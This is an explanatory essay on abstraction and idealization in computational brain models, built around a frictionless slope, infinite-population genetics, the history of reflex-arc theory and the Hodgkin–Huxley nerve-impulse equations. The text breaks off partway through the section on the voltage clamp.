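# Abstraction and idealization in computational models of the brain

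## What abstraction and idealization are, and how a model becomes a claim about reality

A computational model of the brain is a set of equations or a computer program that describes how nerve cells or larger parts of the brain behave. The human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, and nobody has a complete description of even one, so modellers have to simplify. They can do this in two ways. Abstraction means leaving out features of the brain without saying anything false about what remains, and idealization means deliberately describing the brain as having features it does not have. The real thing that a model is about, such as a brain, a gas or a population of moths, is called its target system.

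Simplified descriptions have shaped brain science for well over a century. Physiologists described the whole brain as a collection of reflexes, and later scientists described it as a computer and as a statistical reasoner. Many of these descriptions predicted well, but people disagreed about what that success showed. Realists about a model hold that its parts correspond to parts of the real system, while instrumentalists hold that the model is only a tool for predicting or organising data. Choosing between these views in a particular case requires knowing what the modellers left out, which of their assumptions were false, and whether the result holds without those assumptions. The clearest examples come from physics and evolutionary biology, where scientists understand the missing facts well enough to calculate how much ignoring them changes the result.

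### Leaving things out and making things up

Writers on science have used "abstraction" and "idealization" in conflicting ways. In *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) used "abstraction" for leaving things out while still giving a literally true description, and "idealization" for treating a thing as having features it clearly lacks in order to simplify. Martin Thomson-Jones, then publishing as Martin Jones, had reached nearly the same view in 2005. According to *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2024), he held that a description idealizes when it states something false and abstracts when it only omits something true.

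A metro map both abstracts and idealizes. It abstracts by leaving out the streets, so a passenger learns nothing true or false about them from it. It idealizes by showing winding tunnels as straight lines and spacing the stations evenly, which would mislead a passenger who took it literally. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about the simplest models of natural selection. A biologist abstracts by describing a population only in terms of how common each variant of one gene is, and usually also idealizes by supposing that the population is infinite and that no mutations occur. So it is useful to ask of each assumption in a model whether it is an omission or a falsehood.

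Abstractness is a matter of degree, because no description includes everything. "It rained in Paris on Tuesday" is more abstract than "twelve millimetres fell in Paris on Tuesday between two and five o'clock", and both may be true. An idealization is a false assumption that the modeller knows is false, whereas an error is one the modeller believes. Ancient astronomers made an error when they put the Earth at the centre of the heavens, but a navigator who does the same today to work out a ship's position from the stars is idealizing. An idealization can therefore become an error, with no change in wording, if the people who inherit it forget that it was deliberate.

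Approximation is related to abstraction and idealization but distinct from both. In *Models and Theories*, Frigg separates the three with the example of a teacher who wants to calculate the motion of a schoolyard swing. She ignores that the seat is blue and the frame is pine, which are abstractions. She assumes that the ropes have no mass, that there is no air resistance, and that the child's mass sits at a single point, which are idealizations. The resulting equation is hard to solve, so she replaces sin θ with θ, the angle of the swing. This is an approximation because it replaces a mathematical expression with a simpler one close to it. For angles up to 22.5 degrees, the two differ by less than 3 percent.

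Some philosophers doubt that omission and distortion can be neatly separated. *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (Sánchez-Dorado, 2025) discusses Marie Tharp, the oceanographer who mapped the Atlantic floor in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water, so she had to show a landscape that nobody had seen. She shaded the mountains as though the sun shone on them, and she stretched heights forty times more than distances because at true scale the mountains would have looked almost flat. Where she had no depth soundings, she made educated guesses from nearby ones. Leaving out the water made these distortions possible, and both were part of the same process. Sánchez-Dorado concludes that abstraction also involves ordering data and connecting features, which the word "omission" fails to describe. Collin Rice, whom she cites, adds that leaving out one factor often distorts the rest. For example,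 a biologist who ignores the environment will misstate what the genes contribute.

This is a fair account of how people make models, but it is a weaker objection to using the distinction to judge a finished model. A reader can still ask whether taking any one feature of Tharp's map literally would lead to a false belief. The steepness of the slopes would, but the absence of shipwrecks would not.

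### A block on a slope

A sliding block illustrates a mathematical version of Rice's point. Gravity pulls the block down a slope of angle θ, and friction resists. The block's acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of a freely falling object, and μ measures how strongly the two surfaces grip. On a slope of 30 degrees with μ = 0.05, roughly the value for a slippery surface, the acceleration is 4.48 m/s². Physics students usually learn the simpler formula g sin θ, which gives 4.91 m/s², or 9.5 percent too high.

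The simple formula implies that there is no friction, even if we describe friction as merely left out. It gives an acceleration of 4.91, which on that slope is correct only for a block with μ = 0. By contrast, the sentence "the block slides because gravity pulls it" leaves friction out and is still true. As Godfrey-Smith observes, "leaving out" a feature can mean not mentioning it or imagining it absent, and writing an equation usually requires imagining it absent.

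Some descriptions leave out details without idealizing. "The acceleration is at most 4.91 m/s²" is true of the real block however much friction there is. A more ambitious example is the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a population into parts. Godfrey-Smith argues that it can be a literal description of any population that reproduces asexually. But its fitness values are the ones that organisms actually achieved, and they hold for one generation only, so the equation is useful for describing past change and poor for forecasting. Forecasting generally requires idealization.

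The full formula also shows where the idealization stops working. On a slope of 5 degrees, the frictionless formula gives 0.86 m/s² and the full one gives 0.37, so the error is now larger than the answer. Below about 2.9 degrees, a block at rest stays where it is, but the frictionless formula still predicts that it speeds up. The frictionless formula alone doesn't reveal these limits, so physicists find them by putting friction back. Philosophers use the term de-idealization for this procedure of replacing or checking a false assumption to see whether the result survives.

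### Infinite populations

Friction is easy to remove from a model because it has its own parameter, which a physicist can set to zero, but genetic drift has no such parameter. Drift is the part of evolution that comes from chance. Some organisms happen to leave more offspring than others, and each parent in a sexual species passes on a random half of its genes, so the frequency of a gene variant changes randomly from one generation to the next even if the variant is neither useful nor harmful.

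The size of genetic drift, the random change in a variant's frequency, depends on the size of the population. A population of N organisms with two copies of each gene has 2N copies, and the simplest model treats the next generation's copies as 2N random draws from the present ones. If the variant's frequency is now p, the typical chance change in one generation is √(p(1−p)/2N). For p = 0.5 and N = 50 that is 0.05, so a variant starting at 50 percent could easily be at 45 or 55 percent in the next generation. For N = 50,000 it is 0.0016. If the variant instead gives each copy a 1 percent advantage in reproduction, natural selection raises its frequency by about 0.0025 per generation from the same starting point. In the small population, the typical change from drift is twenty times larger than this. In the large one, selection has the larger effect, and it soon dominates because it always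 acts in the same direction while drift does not.

Biologists who want to study selection alone often say that they are assuming an infinite population. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, asks what that can mean. Removing mutation is simple, because the modeller can set its probability to zero. Drift can't be removed this way. Each gene copy has a 50 percent chance of passing to a given offspring, like a fair coin toss, and a fair coin has no parameter that can be set to zero to make the outcome certain. The modeller can instead remove drift indirectly, by increasing the population size. Suppose that selection should take a trait from 50 to 60 percent of the population in one generation. With 10 organisms, the actual result may be far from 60 percent. With 1,000, it will very likely be close, and as the population grows without limit, the probability of a result arbitrarily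 close to 60 percent approaches 1.

The last step, putting infinity itself into the model, fails. Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, points out that frequencies between 0 and 1 make no sense in a population with infinitely many members, since infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. Strevens illustrates this with two infinite piles of organisms, As and Bs. If the organisms are lined up by taking one from each pile in turn, half the line are As, but if two As are taken for every B, two thirds are. Neither pile runs out, and nothing in nature favours one order over the other. Evolution consists of changes in frequencies, so an infinite population could not evolve.

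Yet the models work, and Strevens and Abrams give different explanations of why. Strevens thinks biologists are extrapolating. They have, in effect, a series of models of ever larger finite populations, each tracking only frequencies, and the series approaches a model without chance. That final model does not include population size. Biologists treat it as a model of an infinite population by convention, because they reached it through models of ever larger populations.

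Abrams looked at how working biologists use the phrase "infinite population" and concluded that it is a figure of speech. Biologists use it to say that they have left out certain effects of drift, and which effects depends on the context. In a 2015 study of plant and animal breeding, Vagne and colleagues described populations "of infinite size", but they calculated each generation's frequencies directly from those of the generation before, and infinity appears nowhere in their mathematics. John Gillespie's textbook has a simulation with no drift and a stated population of 5,000. The program uses that number only to determine when the rare variant has died out, so that it can stop. In another textbook, Brian and Deborah Charlesworth leave drift out of the first part of a derivation but later include one of its effects, the loss of new mutations by chance.

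Abrams's examples count against extrapolation as a general account, because a single derivation cannot have both a finite population and one that grows without limit. Strevens may still be right about why the calculation can be trusted when the population is large. Abrams and Strevens hardly differ on the practical question. The calculation relies on the false assumption that drift is absent, and calling the population "infinite" adds nothing to that assumption. A reader of such a model should ask whether drift matters to the question at hand. The answer is different for 50 organisms than for 50,000, and it also depends on the number of generations. Even with 50,000 organisms, the chance changes build up to about 0.016 after a hundred generations.

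### Why modellers idealize, and how they check

Philosophers have not agreed on what idealization is for. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts the reasons for idealizing into three groups, and the modeller has to prove something different for each.

One reason to idealize is to make a problem solvable. The modeller distorts the system because the full calculation is too hard, and expects to put the complications back later. The philosopher Ernan McMullin called this Galilean idealization, after Galileo's habit of studying motion without the complications. McMullin's example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) describes in detail. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed, the electron as a small body in a definite orbit, and the electron's speed as low enough to ignore relativity. He also assumed that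 the orbiting electron emits no light, which contradicted the physics of the time. From these assumptions he calculated the Rydberg constant, which determines the colours of light hydrogen emits, and came close to the measured value. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld put relativity back. His version accounted for finer details in hydrogen's light and reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved slowly. Physicists then knew that Bohr's results did not depend on ignoring relativity, and roughly how much accuracy he had lost.

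Another reason to idealize is to isolate the factors that matter, which Weisberg calls minimalist idealization. The gene that causes sickle-cell anaemia persists in regions with malaria because a person with one copy resists malaria, even though two copies cause severe disease. Strevens notes that a model with neither drift nor mutation explains this persistence well. He holds that these falsehoods are informative, because a biologist who sets drift to zero is telling readers that drift makes no difference to this outcome. Unlike Bohr, this biologist has no reason to put the missing factor back, but does need evidence that it is irrelevant.

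Scientists may also keep several models that contradict one another. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) argues that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so biologists need several. Nuclear physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as a set of particles moving almost independently in shells for others. Both models predict well, but a nucleus cannot literally be both. This is a serious problem for the view that accurate predictions are enough reason to read a model literally.

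De-idealization has critics. Weisberg describes the aim of Galilean idealization as a complete representation of the system, which nobody ever has. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists do not start from the full facts and simplify, so there is no series of simplifications to reverse. Angela Potochnik goes further and argues that scientists put little effort into removing many idealizations because greater accuracy is not their goal. Luo and Chua accept much of this as a description of practice but reject the conclusion. Sommerfeld's model could be used to check Bohr's without giving a complete account of the hydrogen atom. It was still idealized, since Sommerfeld knew nothing of the proton's inner structure, but it only had to be less idealized than Bohr's in one respect. On Luo and Chua's view, scientists can check a model by relaxing one assumption or by comparing it with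 a different model or with measurement, and each check supports the model only within certain limits. This standard seems more useful because scientists can meet it and it makes the result specific.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a further condition, proposed by Ronald Laymon, that conclusions carry over from an ideal case to real ones only if real systems behave more and more like the ideal as they come closer to it. The sliding block meets this condition, since its acceleration rises smoothly towards 4.91 m/s² as the surface gets smoother. Some systems don't, because their behaviour at the limit differs from their behaviour anywhere near it. Theorists who suppose that a patch of brain contains infinitely many neurons have to find out whether the condition holds for their model.

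### From the model to the world

Godfrey-Smith thinks that much model-building is the study of imaginary things. A scientist who works on a neural network too simple to exist is trying to understand that imaginary network, much as a novelist works out an imaginary town. The scientist then speaks as though the description were about the real system. For example, a physicist who says "gas molecules are points" seems to be describing real gases, but can defend only the claim that real gases resemble an imaginary gas of points closely enough in certain respects, such as how pressure changes with volume. The short sentence is convenient but leaves out "in certain respects". Philosophers of neuroscience, including Michael Kirchhoff and Mazviita Chirimuuta, have asked how much of a brain model still holds once that qualification is restored.

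Godfrey-Smith describes three mistakes that are easy to make at this point. In one, a scientist leaves something out, finds the result useful, and infers that the missing thing does not exist. For instance, a geneticist who gets good results by following one gene at a time might come to believe that genes do not affect how other genes work.

A subtler mistake is reification, treating a product of description as though it were a thing or a cause in the target. Godfrey-Smith cites the geneticist Richard Lewontin's criticism of heritability. The heritability of height is the share of the variation in height within a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. It would rise if everyone's diet became equally good, even if no one's genes changed. Yet people speak of this summary of a population as a force inside each person that produces a certain percentage of that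 person's height.

With idealization, the mistake is to conclude that the target has nothing in it beyond what the idealized description covers. This mistake is easier to make than it is with abstraction. Someone who leaves friction out of a model would still have to add the claim that there is none, but someone who sets the coefficient of friction μ to 0 has already stated that claim and only has to forget that it was a pretence.

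The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead named a wider version of these mistakes the fallacy of misplaced concreteness in *Science and the modern world* (1925). He described it as "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His main example was the picture of nature that physicists had inherited from the seventeenth century, in which the world is matter, and each piece of matter is simply at a certain place at a certain instant. He thought this picture astoundingly successful as a way of organising research, but wrongly taken for the most basic fact about nature, when it was reached by leaving a great deal out. He argued that if nothing in one instant refers to any other, nature gives no reason to expect tomorrow to resemble today, and that if nature is only matter in motion, the rose has no scent of its own. He found the whole conception "quite unbelievable". The French philosopher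 Henri Bergson held that the intellect is bound to distort nature in this way, but Whitehead thought the error accidental and avoidable.

An accusation of reification needs an argument, though, because the people accused usually believe they have discovered something. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges this and says that examples will often be tendentious. His own example is the biologist George Williams's 1992 claim that information is a basic ingredient of the universe, alongside matter and energy, and that genes belong to the domain of information. Godfrey-Smith accepts that genes carry information about the make-up of proteins but regards the rest of the claim as extravagant. Williams would have said that evolutionary theory had revealed a real feature of the world.

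Tharp's drawings of the Atlantic floor showed a deep valley running along the crest of the underwater mountains. A valley there suggested that the continents were moving apart, which most geologists of the time rejected, and her colleague Bruce Heezen at one point dismissed the idea as "girl talk". The valley was real, and it became evidence for the theory of plate tectonics. The steep slopes beside it came from the drawings' fortyfold vertical stretching. Both features looked equally convincing on paper, but redrawing the soundings at true scale could distinguish them. The slopes would flatten, while the valley, though barely visible, would still be in the measurements.

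### Neurons, spikes and firing rates

Brain modellers apply the same operations to nerve cells, or neurons. A typical neuron receives signals on short branches called dendrites and sends them along one long fibre called an axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. If incoming signals raise that voltage past a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical impulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. A given neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so mostly their number and timing vary. The axon ends at junctions with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron either more or less likely to spike. A neuron in the outer layer of the brain may have thousands of synapses. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, so a neuron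 that produces 12 spikes in a fifth of a second has a rate of 60. As a description of that fifth of a second, the rate is an abstraction, because it is true but omits the timing of the individual spikes. A modeller who writes equations in which neurons send one another a smoothly varying rate has idealized, because axons carry spikes. Someone who then looks for the rate inside the cell, as a further thing that causes the spikes, has reified it.

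## The reflex arc as a theory of the whole brain

A reflex is an automatic response to a stimulus, such as blinking when something flies at the eye, and the reflex arc is the chain of cells that produces it. In the first decades of the twentieth century, many physiologists and psychologists held that the whole nervous system consists of such arcs, and that walking, learning and even thinking are combinations of reflexes. The psychologist Franklin Fearing wrote in 1930 that the reflex had dominated the study of behaviour much as Newton's hypotheses had dominated physics. Scientists still use Newton's mechanics but no longer use the general reflex theory, which is why Chirimuuta (2021) studies it in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*.

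### The knee jerk

The best-known reflex is the knee jerk. When a doctor taps the tendon just below the kneecap of a freely hanging leg, the tap slightly stretches the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Stretch sensors inside the muscle produce spikes, which travel along sensory nerve fibres into the spinal cord. There the fibres form synapses directly on motor neurons, whose axons run back to the muscle. If enough spikes arrive together, the motor neurons spike too, the quadriceps contracts and the lower leg kicks forward. Branches of the same sensory fibres excite small cells in the cord that quieten the motor neurons of the opposing muscle at the back of the thigh, so that it does not resist. The quadriceps begins to respond about a fiftieth of a second after the tap. The patient feels the tap, but the kick does not depend on the brain.

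In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906), the British physiologist Charles Sherrington described the general form of the reflex arc. A receptor starts the reaction, a conductor of at least two nerve cells transmits it, and an effector, such as a muscle or gland, carries it out. He called the reflex the unit reaction of the nervous system because he thought it was the smallest nervous event that makes separate organs work together.

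### How experimenters made reflexes simple

Reflexes are less regular in an intact animal than this outline suggests. A patient who hooks the fingers of both hands together and pulls will usually kick harder at the same tap, because signals from the brain change how readily the motor neurons respond. Sherrington removed this influence in cats and dogs by taking out the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, by decapitating them, or by cutting the spinal cord. Physiologists called an animal with a cut spinal cord a "spinal" animal.

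Sherrington could then apply one stimulus at a time. Rubbing the skin behind a spinal dog's shoulder makes the hind leg on that side scratch about four times a second. A harmful stimulus to the foot makes the same leg bend and stay bent. When he applied both, the scratching stopped, and it returned after he removed the harmful stimulus. He explained that both reflexes end on the same motor neurons, which he called their final common path. These neurons cannot drive a rhythm and a steady pull at once, so one reflex displaces the other.

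The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov needed dogs with intact brains to study learning, so he simplified their surroundings. He complained that footsteps, slamming doors and even shadows crossing a window spoiled his results, and he had a laboratory built in Petrograd to shut them out. The dog stood there in a harness, out of contact with other dogs and the experimenter.

### Sherrington's convenient fiction

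Sherrington did not believe that these methods had uncovered a simple reflex that exists on its own. He defined a simple reflex as one that runs its course without affecting any other part of the body. He thought this probably never happens, since all parts of the nervous system are connected and the system is never at rest. He called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction".

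Sherrington found it convenient to treat a reflex as isolated because this let him take a complicated reaction apart. When a dog scratches with its left hind leg, the right one stiffens and helps to hold the dog up. If someone rubs both shoulders at once, only one leg scratches. A physiologist can first study the scratching leg as though it were alone, then add the supporting leg, and then ask how the two sides compete.

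Sherrington called the simple reflex an "abstract conception", but it is also an idealization, because it relies on the assumption that the rest of the dog makes no difference. He knew this was false and warned about where it mattered. A weak reflex of the tail does not disturb a spinal dog's stepping movements, but a strong one stops them. He added that even two reflexes that do not affect each other in a spinal dog might interact in an animal with an intact brain.

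### From the spinal cord to thought

The Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov applied the reflex arc to the mind. In 1862 he found that putting salt crystals on part of a frog's brain made the frog slower to pull its foot out of acid, and he concluded that the brain can suppress spinal reflexes. In *Reflexes of the Brain* (1863) he argued that every mental act begins with stimulation of the senses, and that a thought is a reflex whose final movement the brain has suppressed. This let him treat silent thinking as a reflex, but one without a visible response, which is the easiest part to measure.

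Pavlov gave the idea an experimental method. A dog salivates when food enters its mouth, which he called an unconditioned reflex because the dog is born with it. If an experimenter repeatedly starts a metronome just before feeding the dog, the dog comes to salivate at the ticking alone, which is a conditioned reflex. Conditioned reflexes disappeared when he removed the cerebral cortex, so he located them in the cortex. According to Chirimuuta, he recognised no higher mental structure controlling them and held that these two kinds of reflex determine all action.

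The physiologist Jacques Loeb had already treated reflexes as the elements of brain function in his *Comparative Physiology of the Brain* (1900), and he influenced John Watson, who founded behaviourism in America. Watson declared in 1913 that the aim of psychology was to predict and control behaviour. In 1929 the psychologists Clark Hull and H. D. Baernstein reported a growing belief that the conditioned reflex was the basis of "the entire mental life", and proposed to test this by building a machine that learned in the same way. Sherrington never accepted that reflexes explain all of mental life.

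The behaviourist B. F. Skinner (1931) made an equally broad claim, that the principle of the reflex is adequate for describing behaviour, but by a reflex he meant only an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. On that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether behaviour is "really" a sum of reflexes. Skinner was thus an instrumentalist about the reflex, whereas Pavlov was a realist, so evidence that no fixed reflex exists in the intact brain counts much more directly against Pavlov.

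### Dewey's circuit

The American philosopher John Dewey had attacked the use of the reflex arc in psychology ten years before Sherrington's book appeared. Psychologists of the time explained a child's encounter with a candle as two reflexes in a row. The light is a stimulus and reaching is the response, and then the burn is a stimulus and pulling back is the response. In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey objected that the sequence begins with looking, not with a sensation of light, and that movements of the eyes, head and body help determine what the child sees. The child then keeps looking in order to guide the hand, so seeing continues through the supposed response. The burn changes what the child sees from then on, because the flame now looks like something that hurts. Dewey concluded that the process is a circuit, and that "stimulus" and "response" name the parts that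 events play in it.

He made the same point about a sudden noise, which is a different experience for someone reading a book, someone hunting and someone keeping watch alone on a dark night. A psychologist who starts the analysis at the noise leaves out what the person was already doing, which partly determines what the noise is to that person.

Dewey's argument was conceptual, and he offered no experiment. It is weakest against the knee jerk, where the doctor chooses the stimulus and can measure the delay before the muscle responds, though even there the patient's state matters, as the hooked fingers show. Dewey also accepted that "stimulus" and "response" are useful labels for events in settled instincts and habits, such as a hen sitting on eggs. His objection applies most clearly to actions that the animal is still working out, which were the ones the reflex theorists most needed to explain.

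### Stepping without sensation

Walking was a better test, because the theory made a prediction about it. *The flexion synergy, mother of all synergies* recounts that Sherrington saw stepping as basically a series of reflexes that bend the leg, with the leg straightening as a rebound. More generally, he and his followers explained sequences of movement as chains, in which the sensations from each movement set off the next. If such chains fully explained walking, an animal that received no sensation from its legs could not keep up a stepping rhythm.

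Thomas Graham Brown tested this in Sherrington's own laboratory in Liverpool and published the result in 1911. As Calabrese and Marder (2026) describe in *Blue plaque review series*, he cut the sensory nerve roots that serve a cat's hind legs, so no signals from the legs could reach the spinal cord. In one leg he disabled every muscle except one that bends the ankle and one that straightens it, and tied their tendons to levers that recorded their movements on a turning drum. Then he cut the spinal cord just above the region that controls the hind legs. The ankle stayed mostly bent at first and mostly straight at the end. In between, the two muscles contracted alternately, in a rhythm almost the same as the stepping of an animal with its sensory nerves intact.

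Graham Brown concluded that the rhythm arises in the spinal cord and that sensation adjusts it. He later proposed a mechanism with two groups of neurons, which he called half-centres. One group bends the leg, the other straightens it, and each inhibits the other. As the active group tires, its inhibition weakens, the other group becomes active, and the leg reverses direction. Neuroscientists now call a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input a central pattern generator.

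His finding had little effect for fifty years. He gave up research for mountaineering, he had published his fullest account in German during the First World War, and Sherrington did not champion the work. James Gray, a leading zoologist at Cambridge, continued to explain animal movement by chains of reflexes. Then in 1961 Donald Wilson reported that locusts still beat their wings in a coordinated rhythm, though more slowly, after he removed all sensory input from the wings. Wilson had set out to show that this input was essential. By 1983, according to Calabrese and Marder, the field had accepted that such rhythms arise centrally. *Computational Modeling of Spinal Locomotor Circuitry in the Age of Molecular Genetics* describes pattern generators for locomotion as ubiquitous among vertebrates and invertebrates.

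This result refutes the claim that walking is only a chain of reflexes, but it leaves open whether the nervous system has simple units. Chirimuuta omits Graham Brown from her list of critics because he too wanted to break the system into elements, though he proposed a different one.

### Goldstein and Lashley

The German neurologist Kurt Goldstein rejected the search for elements. His evidence, which Chirimuuta summarises from *The Organism* (1934), was that supposedly elementary reactions keep changing. The knee jerk varies with posture and attention. The patch of skin that triggers a dog's scratch reflex shifts from day to day, as Sherrington himself had reported. Researchers took the response in a standard experiment as the normal one and explained every departure from it by adding a factor such as inhibition. Goldstein thought they had no grounds for treating that response as normal.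 He argued that the variable responses are just as lawful if one takes all their causes into account, so the "simple" response is only what an animal does under one unusual set of conditions.

He went further and called reflexes an expression of injury caused by the experimenter. That is too strong for the knee jerk, which any healthy person can show. It better describes a decapitated cat, and he was right that reflex leg movements look quite unlike an animal's walk over familiar ground. He made a similar complaint about Pavlov, arguing that animals rarely meet the precise, repeated pairings of Pavlov's laboratory outside human control, so the experiments reveal more about how people train animals than about how animals learn.

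Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who had studied with Watson, came to doubt the theory through experiments on rats. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) he reported that rats did worse in mazes in proportion to how much of the cortex he had removed, and that the location of the damage made little difference. If a learned habit were a chain of arcs through the cortex, cutting particular links should have destroyed it. The psychologist Walter Hunter replied that a rat uses several senses in a maze, so a larger injury deprives it of more cues, an explanation that a reflex theorist could accept. In his 1931 answer, Lashley complained that textbook authors had copied a simple account of the reflex from one another until students took it on faith and lost sight of its "many unsubstantiated assumptions".

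Lashley's later argument about speed was harder to answer. In a 1951 paper on the order of actions, he noted that a musician's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second. That leaves too little time for the sensation of each stroke to trigger the next, so the brain must prepare the sequence in advance.

### What survived and what failed

Physiologists still accept the spinal reflexes. They can trace the cells of the knee jerk, time it and predict how nerve damage will change it, and neurologists still use it to find injuries of the spinal cord and its nerves. Sherrington's work on inhibition and on competition between reflexes has also lasted. In *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain*, Chirimuuta (2024) notes that textbooks still show the reflex arc but that neuroscientists no longer believe all nervous system activity breaks down into reflexes.

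The reflex arc failed as a theory of the whole brain because the theory required arcs to be sufficient to produce behavior and to stay the same when combined. Graham Brown showed that they were not sufficient even for stepping, and the variability Goldstein stressed showed that they did not stay the same. Defenders of the theory could explain almost any missing response by saying that the brain had inhibited it. They usually had no independent evidence of the inhibition, so results that should have counted against the theory were explained away.

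### Two readings of the episode

Chirimuuta sees the reflex theory as a simplification that went wrong. On her account, Loeb and Pavlov admired the analytical methods of physics and expected to find simple, stable elements underlying complex behaviour, but the stability they found depended heavily on their surgery and isolation chambers. She grants that this objection does little damage to Skinner, who wanted to control behaviour and made no claim about hidden elements, so she judges his version by its practical results. Two of his former assistants, Keller and Marian Breland, started a business training animals for commercial displays. They reported in 1961 that instinctive behaviour kept disrupting what they had trained. A raccoon that had learned to drop coins into a box began to rub them together instead, as raccoons do with food. From this failure outside the laboratory, Chirimuuta concludes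 that even a simplification that claims only to be useful may be useful only under artificial conditions.

The rival reading is that this was ordinary scientific correction. Scientists proposed a simple theory, tested it, kept the spinal reflexes and dropped the rest. The history of stepping supports this reading. Graham Brown was a member of Sherrington's laboratory, Wilson published a result that contradicted his own expectation, and researchers replaced the chain of reflexes with a better circuit. They are still correcting it, since nobody has yet identified the complete circuit for walking in vertebrates. But the correction took half a century, and some researchers who recorded central rhythms during that time still insisted that sensory input was necessary. Calabrese and Marder, who fully accept the modern result, regard the delay as a lesson in how powerful voices can drown out dissenters.

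The correction reading fits the wider theory of mind less well. Psychologists and neuroscientists largely abandoned that theory in the mid-twentieth century, when comparing the brain to a computer offered another way to simplify. Chirimuuta says she cannot judge how much the critics contributed to the decline without further historical research. The theory may therefore have lost its followers mainly because they found the computer comparison more attractive.

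The stepping experiment also suggests that the artificial methods deserve only part of the blame. Graham Brown's cat, with its sensory roots cut and all but two muscles of one leg disabled, was at least as far from a normal animal as any of Sherrington's, but he drew a narrower conclusion from it than the reflex theorists drew from theirs. He concluded that the spinal cord can produce the stepping rhythm by itself, and that a cat stalking prey over rough ground would still need its reflexes to adjust each step.

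## The Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the nerve impulse

Sherrington's reflex arcs depend on impulses travelling along nerve fibres, but when he wrote in 1906 nobody could explain how a fibre produces one. The British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained it with a set of equations in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952). They worked on the giant axon of the squid, which can be a millimetre thick, so they could thread an electrode along the inside.

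Hodgkin and Huxley inherited their theory from the German physiologist Julius Bernstein. The fluid inside a nerve cell contains much more potassium and much less sodium than the fluid outside, both in the form of positively charged atoms, called ions. As Brown (2022) explains in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, Bernstein proposed in 1902 that the resting membrane lets only potassium through, and that some of it leaks out and leaves the inside negative. During an impulse, he thought, the membrane briefly lets other ions through too, and the voltage rises to zero. In 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley pushed an electrode into a squid axon and saw the voltage inside go well past zero, from about −45 millivolts at rest to about +40 at the peak (Huxley, 2002). Bernstein's theory could not explain a positive voltage, but an inflow of sodium could.

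### The equation

In modern notation, the 1952 equation for a small patch of membrane is:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the squid axon, per square centimetre where relevant |
|---|---|---|
| V | Voltage inside the fibre relative to outside | About −65 mV at rest, by today's convention |
| t | Time | In milliseconds |
| C | Capacitance: the charge the membrane stores per volt | 1 microfarad |
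| I | Current from an electrode or a neighbouring stretch of fibre | Depends on the experiment |
| g_Na, g_K | Greatest possible conductance (ease of flow) for sodium and for potassium | 120 and 36 millisiemens |
| g_L | Conductance of a small constant leak, mostly chloride | 0.3 millisiemens |
| E_Na, E_K, E_L | Voltage at which each current stops | +50, −77 and −54 mV |
| m, h, n | Fractions between 0 and 1 that vary with voltage and time | 0.05, 0.60 and 0.32 at rest |

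Each of the last three terms is a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage, as in Ohm's law for a wire. Sodium flows in whenever V is below +50 mV. At +50 mV, the positive charge inside repels sodium ions as strongly as their higher concentration outside drives them in, so the net flow stops.

The fractions m, h and n determine how much of each conductance is available. The potassium fraction n obeys dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage, and m and h obey equations of the same form. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical picture in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, all four are in position with probability n⁴. Sodium would need three activating particles in place (m³) and no blocking particle in the way (h).

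At rest, n⁴ is 0.01 and m³h is less than 0.0001, so the potassium conductance is one percent of its maximum and the sodium conductance is almost zero. Potassium carries 4.4 microamperes out through each square centimetre of membrane, while sodium carries 1.2 in and the leak carries 3.2 in. These currents cancel, so the voltage stays constant.

### One impulse

When a brief shock raises the voltage by 15 mV in an axon at about 6°C, the fraction m adjusts with a time constant of about 0.4 milliseconds, while the time constants of h and n are more than 4 milliseconds. The sodium conductance therefore grows before changes in h and n can counteract it. Sodium enters and raises the voltage, which raises m, which lets in more sodium. This feedback drives the voltage to roughly 100 mV above its resting value.

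At that voltage, h and n respond faster, each in about one millisecond. As h falls, the sodium current shuts off, a process called inactivation. As n rises, potassium flows out and the voltage drops. It stays below its resting value for some milliseconds because n is slow to fall again. During that time h is still low and n still high, so a second shock produces a weak impulse or none, as it does in a real axon.

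The equation also produces a threshold, though no term in it specifies one. In the calculations, a shock of 7 mV set off a full impulse, while the response to a shock of 6 mV died away. The measured threshold was about 8 mV.

### How the experimenters fixed the curves

The feedback between voltage and conductance makes an impulse hard to analyse because both change at once. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this feedback loop with the voltage clamp, an electronic circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. As Sterratt notes in *The Hodgkin–Huxley Model of the Action Potential*, no current charges the membrane while the voltage is constant, so the recorded current is the ionic current.

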